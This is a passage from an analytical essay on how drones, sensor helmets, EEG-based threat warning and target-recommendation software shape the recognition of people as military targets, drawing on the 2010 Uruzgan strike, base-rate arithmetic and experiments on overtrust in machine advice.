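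The two accounts are more compatible than they first seem. The crews did hear the war, but mostly their own side of it. Suchman, drawing on Hussain, similarly observes in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that operators work amid noisy feeds from analysts and observers but hear nothing of life on the ground. An operator can thus be absorbed in the fight and detached from the people on the screen at the same time.

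*Drone Personnel (2017)* notes that academic writing often portrays drone crews as video game players, or as present-day Eichmanns, after the Nazi official who organised deportations. Hussain and Gregory both reject the comparison with games, but for different reasons. Hussain says that games are deeply immersive and drone footage is not. Gregory says that the footage is immersive too, and lacks the pauses and restarts of a game. The sensor operators who tilted their heads support Gregory's view.

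It is unclear how seeing people through a device affects willingness to kill them. Dave Grossman, an American officer who studied killing in war, found no psychiatric trauma among people who killed at ranges where they could not perceive individual victims without a device, but he wrote before anyone had armed a drone. Later reports of traumatised drone crews suggest that a detailed picture may undo some of the protection that distance gives. Gregory takes these reports seriously but concedes that anecdotes cannot settle the question.

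### The label in the picture

A standard video camera produces over 100,000 frames an hour, and by 2011 the Air Force had archived 400,000 hours of drone video, more than anyone could watch. In April 2017 the Pentagon announced Project Maven, which set out to automate part of the watching. According to Suchman, its first task was to label objects in drone video as a step towards automatic "object detection, classification, and alerts".

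A classifier of this kind learns from pictures that people have labeled, adjusting itself until its own labels mostly agree with theirs. When it receives a new picture, it draws a box around any region that resembles one of its categories closely enough and labels the box with that category. Its labels therefore depend on the categories and examples it was given. If the examples contained many men with rifles and few men with shovels, it may well label a man with a shovel as a man with a rifle.

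The label in the farmer's case combines Ihde's two relations. The operator looked through the camera at the field and also read the word "armed", so on the scene-or-verdict test she got both, with the verdict drawn on top of the scene. She could compare the two, but both came from the same infrared detector. If a wooden handle and a rifle barrel look alike in heat, comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. A second camera that worked in visible light would have been a better check than looking longer at the infrared picture.

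The wording of the label also matters. She could confirm "person" at a glance, and "person with long object" fairly describes what the detector recorded. "Armed" depends on a further inference that the object is a weapon, but the label doesn't show that inference, which was where the error occurred.

When software draws no box around part of the picture, it has in effect classified that part as unimportant. The operator cannot see this classification, and one who relies on boxes may never look there. If a child had been sitting in the shade at the edge of the field, the missing box would have mattered more than the one around the farmer.

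### Helmets that merge several sensors

Sensor helmets display images in front of the soldier's eyes. A helmet might combine a camera that amplifies faint light with one that detects heat, and add map symbols and markers from other units. The U.S. Army has worked for years on such a headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, and in 2025 Anduril took over its development from Microsoft.

The picture in such a display may match nothing that anyone could see without it. Verbeek discusses a comparable example from art, in which two identically shaped objects, one wooden and one bronze, appear through a stereoscope as a single solid object made of both materials, though wood and bronze do not mix. Viewers find it highly realistic even though no such object exists. A merged night picture does show real people and walls, but the wearer may be unable to tell whether a particular outline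 came from light, from heat or from a program that sharpened the edges.

A helmet display is probably easier to stop noticing than a screen on a desk, because the picture moves as the wearer turns her head. But a soldier wearing one can check what she sees more easily than someone watching drone video, because she is at the scene. In daylight she can lift the visor, listen, call out or ask the person beside her. In darkness she can still do most of these, though she may see nothing with the visor lifted.

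Markers make the picture less a view of the scene and more a set of judgments about it. A red symbol over a doorway could come from a comrade who saw a gunman go in, a classifier on a drone, or a week-old intelligence report. If all three produce the same symbol, the wearer can't tell which markers to doubt. Designers could fix part of this by showing each marker's source and age, but that would make the view more crowded.

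### Reading the observer's brain

In all the devices so far, a person examines what a machine has produced. DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, a programme it launched in 2008, added a stage at which a machine examined the person. Its purpose was to help soldiers spot distant threats when they had no drone or advanced radar to rely on. It worked in steps:

1. A 120-megapixel video camera on a tripod watched a field of view 120 degrees wide.
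2. Software picked out parts of the picture that might contain a threat. HRL Laboratories, one of the developers, used programs that imitate the way the brain's visual cortex scans a complicated scene, according to Microwave Journal's *HRL to continue work on bio-inspired cognitive technology threat warning system*.
3. A screen flashed these parts at an operator, about ten images a second on average.
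4. A cap of electrodes recorded the electrical activity of the operator's brain. The computer looked for the P300, a brain signal that researchers associate with evaluating or categorising what one perceives.
5. The system then highlighted the images that had set off the signal for further review, as Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* describes.

The P300 is named for its timing, roughly 300 milliseconds after the image appears. At ten images a second, about three more have appeared by then, so the computer must match each signal to an earlier picture. DARPA reasoned that the brain picks up unusual sights even when the person is not consciously aware of them.

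In tests, the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour, with birds and swaying branches among the causes. With an operator wearing the cap, the number fell to five an hour. DARPA reported a target recognition rate of 91 percent and said that adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100 percent. The field tests took place in desert, tropical terrain and open country.

These are DARPA's own figures. HRL Laboratories' *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011) repeats a success rate above 90 percent, but HRL helped to build the system, so this is hardly an independent check. DARPA set the false alarms against 2,304 "target events" an hour without explaining what counted as one. If the events were real targets, one appeared about every second and a half. If they were everything the software flagged, subtracting the 810 false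 alarms still leaves about 1,500 real targets an hour, or one every two and a half seconds. A soldier on an ordinary watch would presumably see far fewer.

The bigger gap is that DARPA's figures don't show how much the brain signal contributed. DARPA compared software alone with software plus a person in a cap, but did not report a trial in which the same person looked at the same images without the cap and pressed a button. Some of the improvement must have come from having a human look at the pictures, since people are good at recognising birds. The cap may also have made this much faster, because pressing a button takes longer than producing a brain signal.

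By the three tests, this is the strangest device in the series. The operator notices the cap and the flickering screen, but need not notice the response that the computer is meant to detect. A tenth of a second is too short to check anything. Images highlighted for review can be examined properly afterwards, but those that set off no signal may never be. Although the operator sees a stream of scenes, the system registers only that something in a scene stood out, which might well be a farmer with a shovel in an empty field.

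Verbeek's formula needs another layer here:

computer → (person → (camera → world))

The person has become one of the sensors. The steps in spotting a target can still be traced: the camera recorded, the software selected, the brain responded and the computer sorted. But a person's reaction can now count towards identifying a target before she has formed an opinion about it, which raises difficult questions for criminal law. DARPA's design allowed her to form an opinion at the review stage, and a version without that stage would be a much more serious matter.

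### Seeing as part of the weapon

The French theorist Paul Virilio argued in *War and Cinema* that the history of twentieth-century war is inseparable from the history of film and optics. Hussain quotes his description of aiming as "a geometrification of looking", in which a gunner puts the eye, the sight and the target on one imaginary line. Virilio thought that by 1914 aviation was turning from a way of flying into a way of seeing.

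Antoine Bousquet, a scholar of war, goes further in a sentence Suchman quotes from his *Lethal Visions* (2017). He writes that perception is "caught up in an unrelenting process of becoming weapon", rather than the weapon mainly becoming an extension of the eye. The Transnational Institute's *Drone* describes a related ambition to integrate imaging and weapons so completely that seeing and killing are effectively one act.

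This is too strong as a general claim about military perception. Drones record vast amounts of uneventful video. A soldier with binoculars is often trying to find out whether there is anything to attack, and she may decide that there isn't. As long as somebody considers what the sensors show, perception can still lead to either an attack or a decision not to attack.

The claim fits better the less there is between the sensor and the strike. In 2011 Gregory wrote that it usually took 30 to 45 minutes to attack a newly discovered target. The Air Force wanted to cut this to less than two minutes, and one writer expected it to take seconds by 2025. In an autonomous weapon system, a match in the sensor data is enough to trigger the attack, so Bousquet's phrase is close to literally true. It isn't true of the drone that killed the farmer, because the label alone did not send the drone towards him,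 and the operator could have looked at the same picture and declined to attack.

### Whether any of this is new

An obvious objection is that all perception is mediated. The lens of the eye bends light, the brain fills in the blind spot, and millions of people wear glasses. Soldiers have used telescopes for centuries. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Phenomenology of Drones*, a commentary on Hussain's essay, treats drones as new tools that improve on a long-standing practice.

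Bombing in the Second World War gives this objection considerable support. Peter Johnson, who served in Britain's Bomber Command, recalled that information about the target bored many crews, who wanted to know which colour of marker to bomb. Specialist aircraft dropped the coloured lights, and everyone else aimed at them, as Gregory recounts in *Losing sight*, another post on Geographical Imaginations. In openDemocracy's *Lines of descent*, Gregory quotes the American aviator Charles Lindbergh, who compared bombing in 1944 to watching a cinema screen on the other side of the world.

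A coloured marker is a verdict under the scene-or-verdict test. It meant "bomb here" without giving the reasons, and the crews could hardly check it in the dark, under fire. So people didn't need screens or software to kill on a signal they couldn't evaluate, and the practice predates drones.

The marker still differs from the classifier's label in two ways. First, the marker showed crews where to bomb, and nobody mistook it for an observation about a particular person below. The label "armed" applies to one individual and appears within a detailed picture of him, so it is easy to mistake for something the operator saw. Second, another crew dropped the marker and could explain afterwards what they had seen and why they had dropped it there. A classifier can produce a record of its inputs and scores, but that may not amount to a reason that a person could examine.

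A more philosophical version of the objection is that if people and their devices thoroughly shape each other, there is no natural, unaided perception for a device to distort, and so no line between person and device to blur. *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* finds a tension in the tradition of Ihde and Verbeek. The tradition's general theory holds that humans and technologies constitute one another, but its analyses of particular devices, including Verbeek's hybrids, seem to assume something purely human that the device then mediates. *The "enhanced" warrior (2017)* draws on technical reports, news of accidents and a former drone pilot's account. It concludes that drones discipline their crews' perception in subtle ways, and that "enhancement" is an inadequate description of this.

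The three tests can use as their baseline any second way of looking that goes wrong in different circumstances from the first, even if it is not purely human. A neighbour standing at the edge of the field in thick glasses would also have seen the farmer through a device. Her glasses might blur his face, but they would not make a wooden handle look like a rifle just because the two have a similar temperature. If she had been able to talk to the operator, her report would have been more useful than one from a second analyst watching the thermal video.

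## Recognition of a person as a target

Even if the neighbour at the edge of the field had reported a rifle, somebody would still have had to judge whether soldiers could attack the man carrying it.

### Situational awareness

The operator lacked what the military calls situational awareness. The most cited definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force. Her model, from the 1990s, has three parts: perceiving what is in the surroundings, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The operator correctly perceived a warm figure with something long and thin in its hands, but she mistook the figure for a gunman, which was an error of comprehension. If she also expected him to shoot at someone, that projection was wrong because it was based on the same error.

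Suchman objects that this kind of military thinking assumes a situation already exists out there and that enough information could capture it completely. Mistakes would then come from missing information, and more sensors and faster analysis would fix them. She connects this assumption with the old hope of lifting the "fog of war", an idea that goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Her clearest example is an American officer, Major Brad Dostal, who wrote in 2001 that reconnaissance must supply an understanding of political, cultural, economic and demographic conditions.

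The objection works better against Dostal than against Endsley. Because Endsley separates perceiving from comprehending, her model can describe someone who has an excellent picture of a situation but misunderstands it. Senior officers also have some reason to want that picture. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that they said drones had vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, but adds that video can also prompt commanders to decide too early. Endsley's definition does not, however, explain where an observer's categories come from, which is what interests Suchman. The operator had the label "armed" but not the label "farmer".

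### The apparatus of recognition

Suchman takes her alternative from Karen Barad, a physicist by training who writes on feminist theory and science. Barad uses *apparatus* to mean the whole arrangement of equipment, people and concepts through which things become distinguishable from one another. An *agential cut* is the boundary that a particular apparatus creates, for example between the observer and the thing observed. Barad developed the idea from quantum physics, where light behaves like a wave in one experimental set-up and like a stream of particles in another. According to Barad, the question of which it really is has no answer until someone specifies the set-up.

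A tamer example is airport border control, where officials send citizens to one queue and everyone else to another. The passengers differed before they landed, but they are in those two groups only because the officials arranged the hall that way. If the officials had sorted them by vaccination record, the groups would be different.

Suchman's *apparatus of recognition* consists of the sensors, categories and practices through which someone comes to count as a target. In the farmer's case, it included the infrared detector, the label "armed", the people who chose the training pictures, the rules on when to attack and the operator. Suchman stresses that the observer is part of the apparatus and helps produce what she sees.

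The strength of this claim depends on whether targeting is more like the airport or the light. If it is like the airport, institutions invent the categories and decide who falls into them, but facts about the people exist beforehand. This seems right, since being a target, like being a suspect, is a status that somebody confers. If targeting is like the light, there was no fact about who the man in the field was until the apparatus classified him, which is hard to believe because he had been a farmer for years.

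Suchman's own criticism also depends on facts about the target. She writes that the network behind a 2010 airstrike in Afghanistan "tragically misrecognized its target", which is possible only if there was something about the target to get wrong. Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017), in *Tracking and Targeting*, also deny that violence creates its targets from nothing. The airport version is probably enough for her argument.

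### Hitting the object and choosing it

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance of American nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). For those missiles, accuracy meant landing close to a known military installation thousands of miles away. Suchman argues that officials have since reused the word for counterterrorism, where the difficulty is identifying the right target. A weapon is accurate in one sense if it hits the object that someone designated, as the drone that killed the farmer did, and in another sense if that person designated the right object. She thinks claims of precision systematically confuse the two. Better guidance improves only the first kind of accuracy.

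One of her examples is John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who suggested in 2012 that no earlier weapon had been better for distinguishing terrorists from innocent civilians. He was partly right, because a drone's crew can watch for hours before anyone fires, which gives them more time to work out who somebody is, and a small, precise missile can spare the people next door. But the extra time helps only if the crew can interpret what they see. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* cites a study of Afghan data from 2010–11 in which drone strikes were ten times more likely than strikes by conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Drones and jets may have attacked different kinds of target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the drone.

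Suchman's main figures come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, which counted 3,341 people killed in American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of these, 52 (1.6 percent) were high-value targets, 190 were children and 534 were other civilians. The remaining 2,565 people, more than three-quarters of the dead, were recorded only as "other".

It is easy to read too much into these figures. "Other" means that nobody established who the person was, so the category may include many low-ranking fighters as well as uncounted civilians. The 1.6 percent figure is not a success rate, because the CIA was not always aiming at leaders. According to Suchman and colleagues, its programme moved from killing named individuals to striking people whose "patterns of life" looked suspicious. The counts are also rough. By August 2017, the Bureau estimated that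 all the strikes it had recorded had killed between 6,562 and 9,561 people, including 753 to 1,427 civilians. The figures do support the narrower but still disturbing conclusion that, for most of the people killed, the public cannot tell whether the attackers were accurate in the second sense.

### Movement as evidence

Activity-based intelligence is an attempt to identify enemies who don't wear uniforms by their behaviour. Cameras watch an area for a long time, software registers what moves, and analysts look for patterns that suggest a hostile group. Letitia Long, then director of the U.S. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, promoted the method in 2013. She quoted Edwin Tse of the arms company Northrop Grumman, who wrote that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". She compared the method to searching an ocean for something that might or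 might not be a fish.

Suchman replies that the method turns activity into movement, and movement into changes between video frames, because that is what software can process. Each step loses information. A man who stops by a road at night, digs and leaves might have planted a bomb, or he might have opened an irrigation channel because it was his turn for the water. His movement is evidence, but judging its strength requires local knowledge that the video does not contain.

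The Pentagon set up Project Maven to label objects in drone video. Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote in the founding memorandum that it should turn the military's huge volume of video into usable intelligence "at speed". People labelled 150,000 images by hand for the first training set, using 38 classes of object. The Pentagon disclosed the number of classes but not what they were. Google worked on the project from late 2017. After its employees protested, the company announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and other companies took over the work.

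The secrecy about the 38 classes matters because a class, like the label "armed", can imply more than a camera records. Suchman asks what defines an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press coverage of Maven. If all 38 classes described only appearances, such as "truck" or "person", human analysts had to judge allegiance themselves.

Suchman's evidence doesn't establish her conclusion that automating the analysis "can only" make targeting worse. Most of it concerns strikes that people planned before Maven existed, and labelling software might sometimes make people more careful, for instance by marking a child they had missed. Her evidence does show why better labelling of objects would leave the larger question open. Later software that proposes whole lists of targets makes that question more pressing.

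### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

In the best-documented case of misrecognition, American helicopters destroyed three vehicles full of civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan after a drone crew had watched them for more than three and a half hours. No software classified anyone. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) published the official transcript, which the Los Angeles Times had obtained under freedom of information law. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) calls the transcript the only public record of an armed drone crew during a live operation.

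A Special Forces team had landed before dawn near the village of Khod, with 30 Afghan soldiers and police, to look for a Taliban bomb factory. Its commander had the authority to order a strike, and his air controller spoke to the aircraft by radio, but the team could not see the convoy, according to Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011). A Predator drone crew in Nevada watched the vehicles and described them to the controller. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same pictures. They could text the crew and an operations centre in Kandahar, but they could not talk to the controller.

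The Americans had intercepted Taliban radio messages calling fighters to gather. When a gunship reported three vehicles a few miles to the north at 4:54 a.m., the controller answered that "those vehicles are bad" and that the Americans would have to work on getting "enough to engage". Holder points out that only the vehicles' presence in the wider area connected them with the messages.

To attack, the Americans needed evidence of hostile intent, which their rules defined as a threat of imminent force. Since 2005 the rules had also stated that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate". The category "imminent" was part of the apparatus of recognition, because the same truck on the same road could count as a threat under one definition of the word and not under another.

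The table lists several on-screen observations alongside the words people used for them. It draws on Holder and on Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations), a reconstruction from the investigation file.

| Time | What people saw or reported | What it became |
|---|---|---|
| 5:29 | Cold patches on the passengers' chests | Weapons hidden under their clothes |
| 5:38 | Two children, according to the screeners | "Two possible children", when the pilot told the controller |
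| 5:41 | Something like a scuffle at one of the trucks | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 6:17 | Passengers getting out to pray | Further proof that they were Taliban |
| About 7:10 | Vehicles leaving the area, according to a screener | "May be flanking", in the crew's reply; the controller never received her view |
| 7:38 | Two possible children | Adolescents, and soon a single adolescent |

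When the controller was told that the passengers might include a 12- or 13-year-old, the controller answered that someone of that age with a weapon was just as dangerous. Nobody had reported that this passenger had a weapon. Holder observes that only the words people used for the scene changed in those two minutes.

The crew also called the male passengers "MAMs", for "military-aged males". In practice, this seemingly neutral term suggested that a man was a fighter unless something proved otherwise. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, recommended banning it for that reason.

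The screeners doubted that the vehicles were flanking, but the crew did not pass this on. A military lawyer in Kandahar, Captain Brad Cowan, watched the drone video after 8 a.m. and saw no sign of hostile intent. On his advice, officers there agreed to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The commander at Khod did not know about this plan. He had heard more intercepted messages, believed that the convoy was surrounding his men, and cleared a different pair of helicopters to attack. He later testified that he had reported his decision to Kandahar beforehand, but the investigators' copies of his reports stopped at 6:50.

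The Americans may have caused some of the behaviour they took as evidence against the convoy. Shortly before 7 a.m. two fighter jets that the commander had not wanted flew overhead, and the vehicles turned west. He believed the noise had alerted the convoy. It had looked like an attacking force while it drove towards Khod, and after it turned away it still looked like one, now making a flanking move. When asked what the convoy could have done to avoid the strike, the controller answered "travelled north". If the commander was right about the jets, Suchman's point that the observer is inside the apparatus is literally true here.

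The helicopters fired at about 8:46. Observers reported women within six minutes and children within 25. The passengers were unarmed Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban had persecuted, and they had travelled together in the dark for safety. Village elders named 23 dead, while the American inquiry counted 15 or 16. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives "up to 23". At the time of the strike the vehicles were 15 kilometres from Khod according to one of McHale's investigators, and 21 according to Holder. They had been five to six kilometres away when the gunship's crew first saw them. "How can you not identify us?" a survivor asked in a documentary quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Tracking and targeting*.

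The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* reports that McHale concluded the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. McHale found no breach of the law of war. The US Air Force (2010) described the failings as spread more widely, across air and ground units. Holder thinks both criticisms miss that everyone was so occupied with meeting the conditions for a lawful strike that nobody had the job of asking who the passengers were. He accepts that one case cannot show how common this is, and he does not accuse the crew of knowing the truth and hiding it.

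Holder's account fits the crew and the controller well. It fits the screeners and Cowan less well, since they asked whether the convoy was hostile, and Cowan asked because he was applying the rules. But the screeners were also unreliable, having confirmed rifles that did not exist and reported that there were no women. If the crew had relayed every message, the commander would have had better information about the children and the direction of travel, but worse information about weapons.

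### When almost everyone is a civilian

The people watching the convoy were almost certain from the start that it was hostile. When software scans an entire district, however, hardly anyone in view is a combatant. Eric Schmidt, then chair of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, said in 2017 that AI could not simply "figure out terrorism" because terrorism is rare, which leaves few examples to learn from. Rarity would still be a problem even if there were many examples.

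Suppose a classifier flags 95 percent of combatants (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95 percent of civilians (its specificity). It scans 20,000 people, of whom 1 in 200 is a combatant.

- There are 100 combatants, and it flags 95 of them.
- There are 19,900 civilians, and it flags 5 percent of them, or 995.
- It therefore flags 1,090 people, of whom 95 are combatants.

The chance that a flagged person is a combatant is 95 ÷ 1,090, or about 9 percent. In general form:

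P(combatant | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.005) ÷ (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.087

The classifier's maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate, even though ten of every eleven people it flagged would be civilians. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, it could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 1,900.

The result depends heavily on where the classifier operates. If half the people in view were combatants, as they might be near a front line, 95 percent of the people the same software flagged would be combatants. A commander can therefore infer little from a figure from a test range until he knows how the mix of people there compares with the mix in front of him.

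A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first. A different, equally accurate classifier, looking only at the 1,090 flagged people, would flag about 90 combatants and 50 civilians, raising the share of combatants to 64 percent. Shared errors would shrink that gain. The screeners and the Predator crew agreed about the rifles, but they were watching the same video, so they could have made the same error.

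The same arithmetic applies to soldiers. A soldier who judged 20,000 people at a glance and was right 95 percent of the time about both groups would do equally badly, but a machine can actually judge that many people in an afternoon.

### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the late 2000s that critics should judge autonomous weapons by whether they follow the law of war better than human soldiers do, not by whether they are perfect. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger, revenge and exhaustion. Because a robot has no life to protect, he argues, it could hold its fire until it was more certain, or until someone shot at it. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack its rules did not permit. Legal scholars such as Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman have similarly warned that a ban could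 mean giving up weapons that spare civilians.

Arkin emphasises what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to the story they already believe. The attack in Uruzgan and the 2007 attack in Baghdad that Suchman and colleagues describe both seem to be clear examples. In Baghdad, an American helicopter crew mistook two journalists' cameras for weapons and later fired on a van whose driver had stopped to help a wounded man. At least one person nearby seems to have been armed, which made the mistake easier to make. A machine with no stake in the outcome might have done better in both cases.

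Uruzgan also counts against part of his argument. The ground commander had reason to be afraid, but the people most eager for a strike were the crew in Nevada, who were in no danger. Their bias had other sources, including the first radio message, their loyalty to the troops at Khod and the vocabulary they shared. Some of these could carry over into software. If engineers trained a classifier on images that crews like this one had labelled, it would learn their readiness to identify people as "military-aged males", even though fear would play no part. Jon Lindsay, who served with an American special operations task force in Iraq in 2007–8, found that its elaborate data systems amplified the unit's existing biases, according to his abstract on Geographical Imaginations.

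Arkin's claim compares future machines with soldiers, so evidence that soldiers fail is not enough to support it. It also requires evidence that machines would fail less often at the same task.

### Could a machine ever tell?

Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for United Nations talks, argues that they could not. She calls machine distinction at best an unsolved problem and gives her own view that it is an unsolvable one. She is talking about human targets, and she sets aside defensive systems that respond to clear signals from an incoming device. Her reasons are these:

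- No definition of a civilian exists that a programmer could translate into a recognition algorithm. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.
- Combatants often wear no uniform, so sensors may detect a human being without revealing which kind.
- Rules for soldiers rely on judgement about how they apply to the case at hand, while a machine needs its designers to specify the conditions for action unambiguously.
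- Enemies work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.
- Simulated tests can confirm that software meets its specification, but not that the specification suits a real battlefield. Suchman takes this last point from the computer scientist David Parnas, who made it in the 1980s about missile defence.

The argument from definitions is weaker than it looks. Nobody has written a definition of a cat that a computer could follow, yet software recognises cats because it learned from examples. Suchman replies in a footnote that learning systems still depend on data in formats that someone has specified. This reply was stronger in 2016 than it is now, because general-purpose models can now answer unanticipated questions about a photograph. Answering such questions is still far from judging who is a combatant, but a fixed list of conditions is no longer the only alternative to a human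 being.

Learning from examples brings a different problem. People can check whether a picture shows a cat by looking at it, but a picture may not show whether a man is a fighter. Two men may carry the same rifle along the same road, one to join an ambush and the other to guard his goats, and pictures of them could look identical. Neither a classifier nor a person could tell them apart from the picture alone, because it doesn't contain enough evidence. People have the advantage of being able to get more evidence. They can wait, shout a warning, ask a village elder or stop a car and search it, as the officers in Kandahar had planned to do.

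A machine could also easily pass a test of distinction by almost never attacking. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and engineers could set a very high threshold for attack. Building a weapon that spares civilians and still attacks often enough for an army to want it is harder, and the claim that distinction is "unsolvable" is only interesting when applied to such a weapon.

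Suchman writes that her argument rests on empirical evidence, not principle, and that in 2016 no research result contradicted it. Trial results could therefore count against it. For a trial to be convincing, people outside the developing company would need to run it in terrain the software had not seen, with actors trying to fool the software and combatants as rare as they are in real towns. The trial would have to include people who are surrendering or lying wounded, whom the law also protects. Trained soldiers would judge the same scenes with the same information and time. The testers would need to know independently who everyone was, and to report how many civilians the software and the soldiers each wrongly chose to attack and how many combatants each found. If software matched careful soldiers in several such trials in different places, without retraining in between, Suchman's claim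 that the problem is unsolvable would be much harder to defend.

She could answer, following Parnas, that any trial is more orderly than a war. This is a fair reason to demand many trials and to distrust the first good result, but not to dismiss every result. Armies train and test soldiers in mock villages too, so the same answer would rule out any evidence that soldiers can distinguish civilians from combatants. The early record of Maven fits her scepticism better than Arkin's hopes. Its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, admitted that the team had to do further rounds of work because the training video differed from the trial area, even though the software was only labelling objects at that stage.

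## Approval of targets proposed by software

Project Maven's first software only labelled objects, but some newer decision-support systems propose targets, which a person then approves or rejects. A reviewer who approves almost every target may contribute a lot or nothing, depending on what she does before approving each one.

### Gospel, Lavender and the Maven Smart System

The Israeli military has used two such systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Early press reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike that Lavender proposed. Kahn and colleagues think this was "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. Their only source for this is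 a Washington Post article from December 2024, and they do not cover the wider controversy. Their account is a reason to be cautious about the early reports, but it is far from enough to refute them.

What a reviewer checks matters as well as how long the review takes. A commander might, for example, accept anyone the software rates as at least 80 percent likely to be a fighter. Even if the software's scores are sound, the commander has then accepted, before anyone reviews a name, that up to one in five people on the list may not be fighters. A reviewer could spend an hour on each name confirming that it meets the threshold without asking whether that person is a fighter.

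The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, is named after Project Maven and combines image recognition with other data to help identify targets. Before 2026, the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Kahn and colleagues also write that it cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. That figure may instead describe the saving in staff, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

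Cutting staff this much affects approval because many errors are noticed only when somebody outside the main conversation objects. In Uruzgan, the video analysts and a military lawyer questioned whether the convoy was hostile. A team of 20 has fewer people who might object, although there are also fewer points at which an objection could get lost.

In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, U.S. Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues, citing a March 2026 Bloomberg report, call such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. These figures measure speed and volume, not how often commanders rejected a proposed target or how often they should have.

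Ukraine uses similar systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, to combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) note in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* that the U.S. Army is adopting software that identifies targets for a drone to destroy if a human operator agrees. This is close to the arrangement in the farmer's case.

### Agreeing too much and too little

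Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as the operator did when she marked the farmer. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. The operator would have made an error of omission if she had missed a child in the shade because the software had drawn no box around the child.

People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A rule that only told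 reviewers to be more suspicious of software would not have prevented this error.

Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If only one proposal in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer will find nothing wrong in most of her checks, and she will come to see checking as a waste of time.

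### Changing one's mind for a random robot

Holbrook and colleagues tested how readily people abandon their own judgement when a machine disagrees. Their first experiment used 135 university students, and each session had 12 rounds that worked as follows:

1. The student saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies.
2. One of the photographs reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried and how confident she was.
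3. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with her.
4. The student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot said that it could make mistakes and that the final decision belonged to the student, but not that its advice was random. The researchers had programmed it to disagree in half the rounds regardless of who was right, and nobody learned during the session whether any answer had been correct.

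When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases. They had initially been right 72.1 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after a disagreement. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed their identifications in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, worse than chance. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. People still changed their minds in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

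The researchers call this overtrust, and the participants clearly did trust the robot more than its real ability warranted. But it is not foolish to defer to a partner who seems competent when one's own memory is unclear. The participants did not know the robot's real ability, and it claimed to process this sort of image. Their average initial confidence was about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with than those who did not.

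Participants would have found it hard to work out in a single session that the robot was useless, especially if they didn't know their own accuracy. A student who was right 72 percent of the time would expect a robot that was right 90 percent of the time to disagree with her in about four rounds out of 12, and the random robot disagreed in six. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a confident machine can influence an uncertain person, but it is weaker evidence of what she would do after months with a system whose record she knew.

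In both experiments, people were more reluctant to give up an initial judgement that the target was civilian than one that it was an enemy. The researchers suggest that bad advice to attack may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back. Relying on this as a safeguard would be unwise where the list contains only proposals to attack.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

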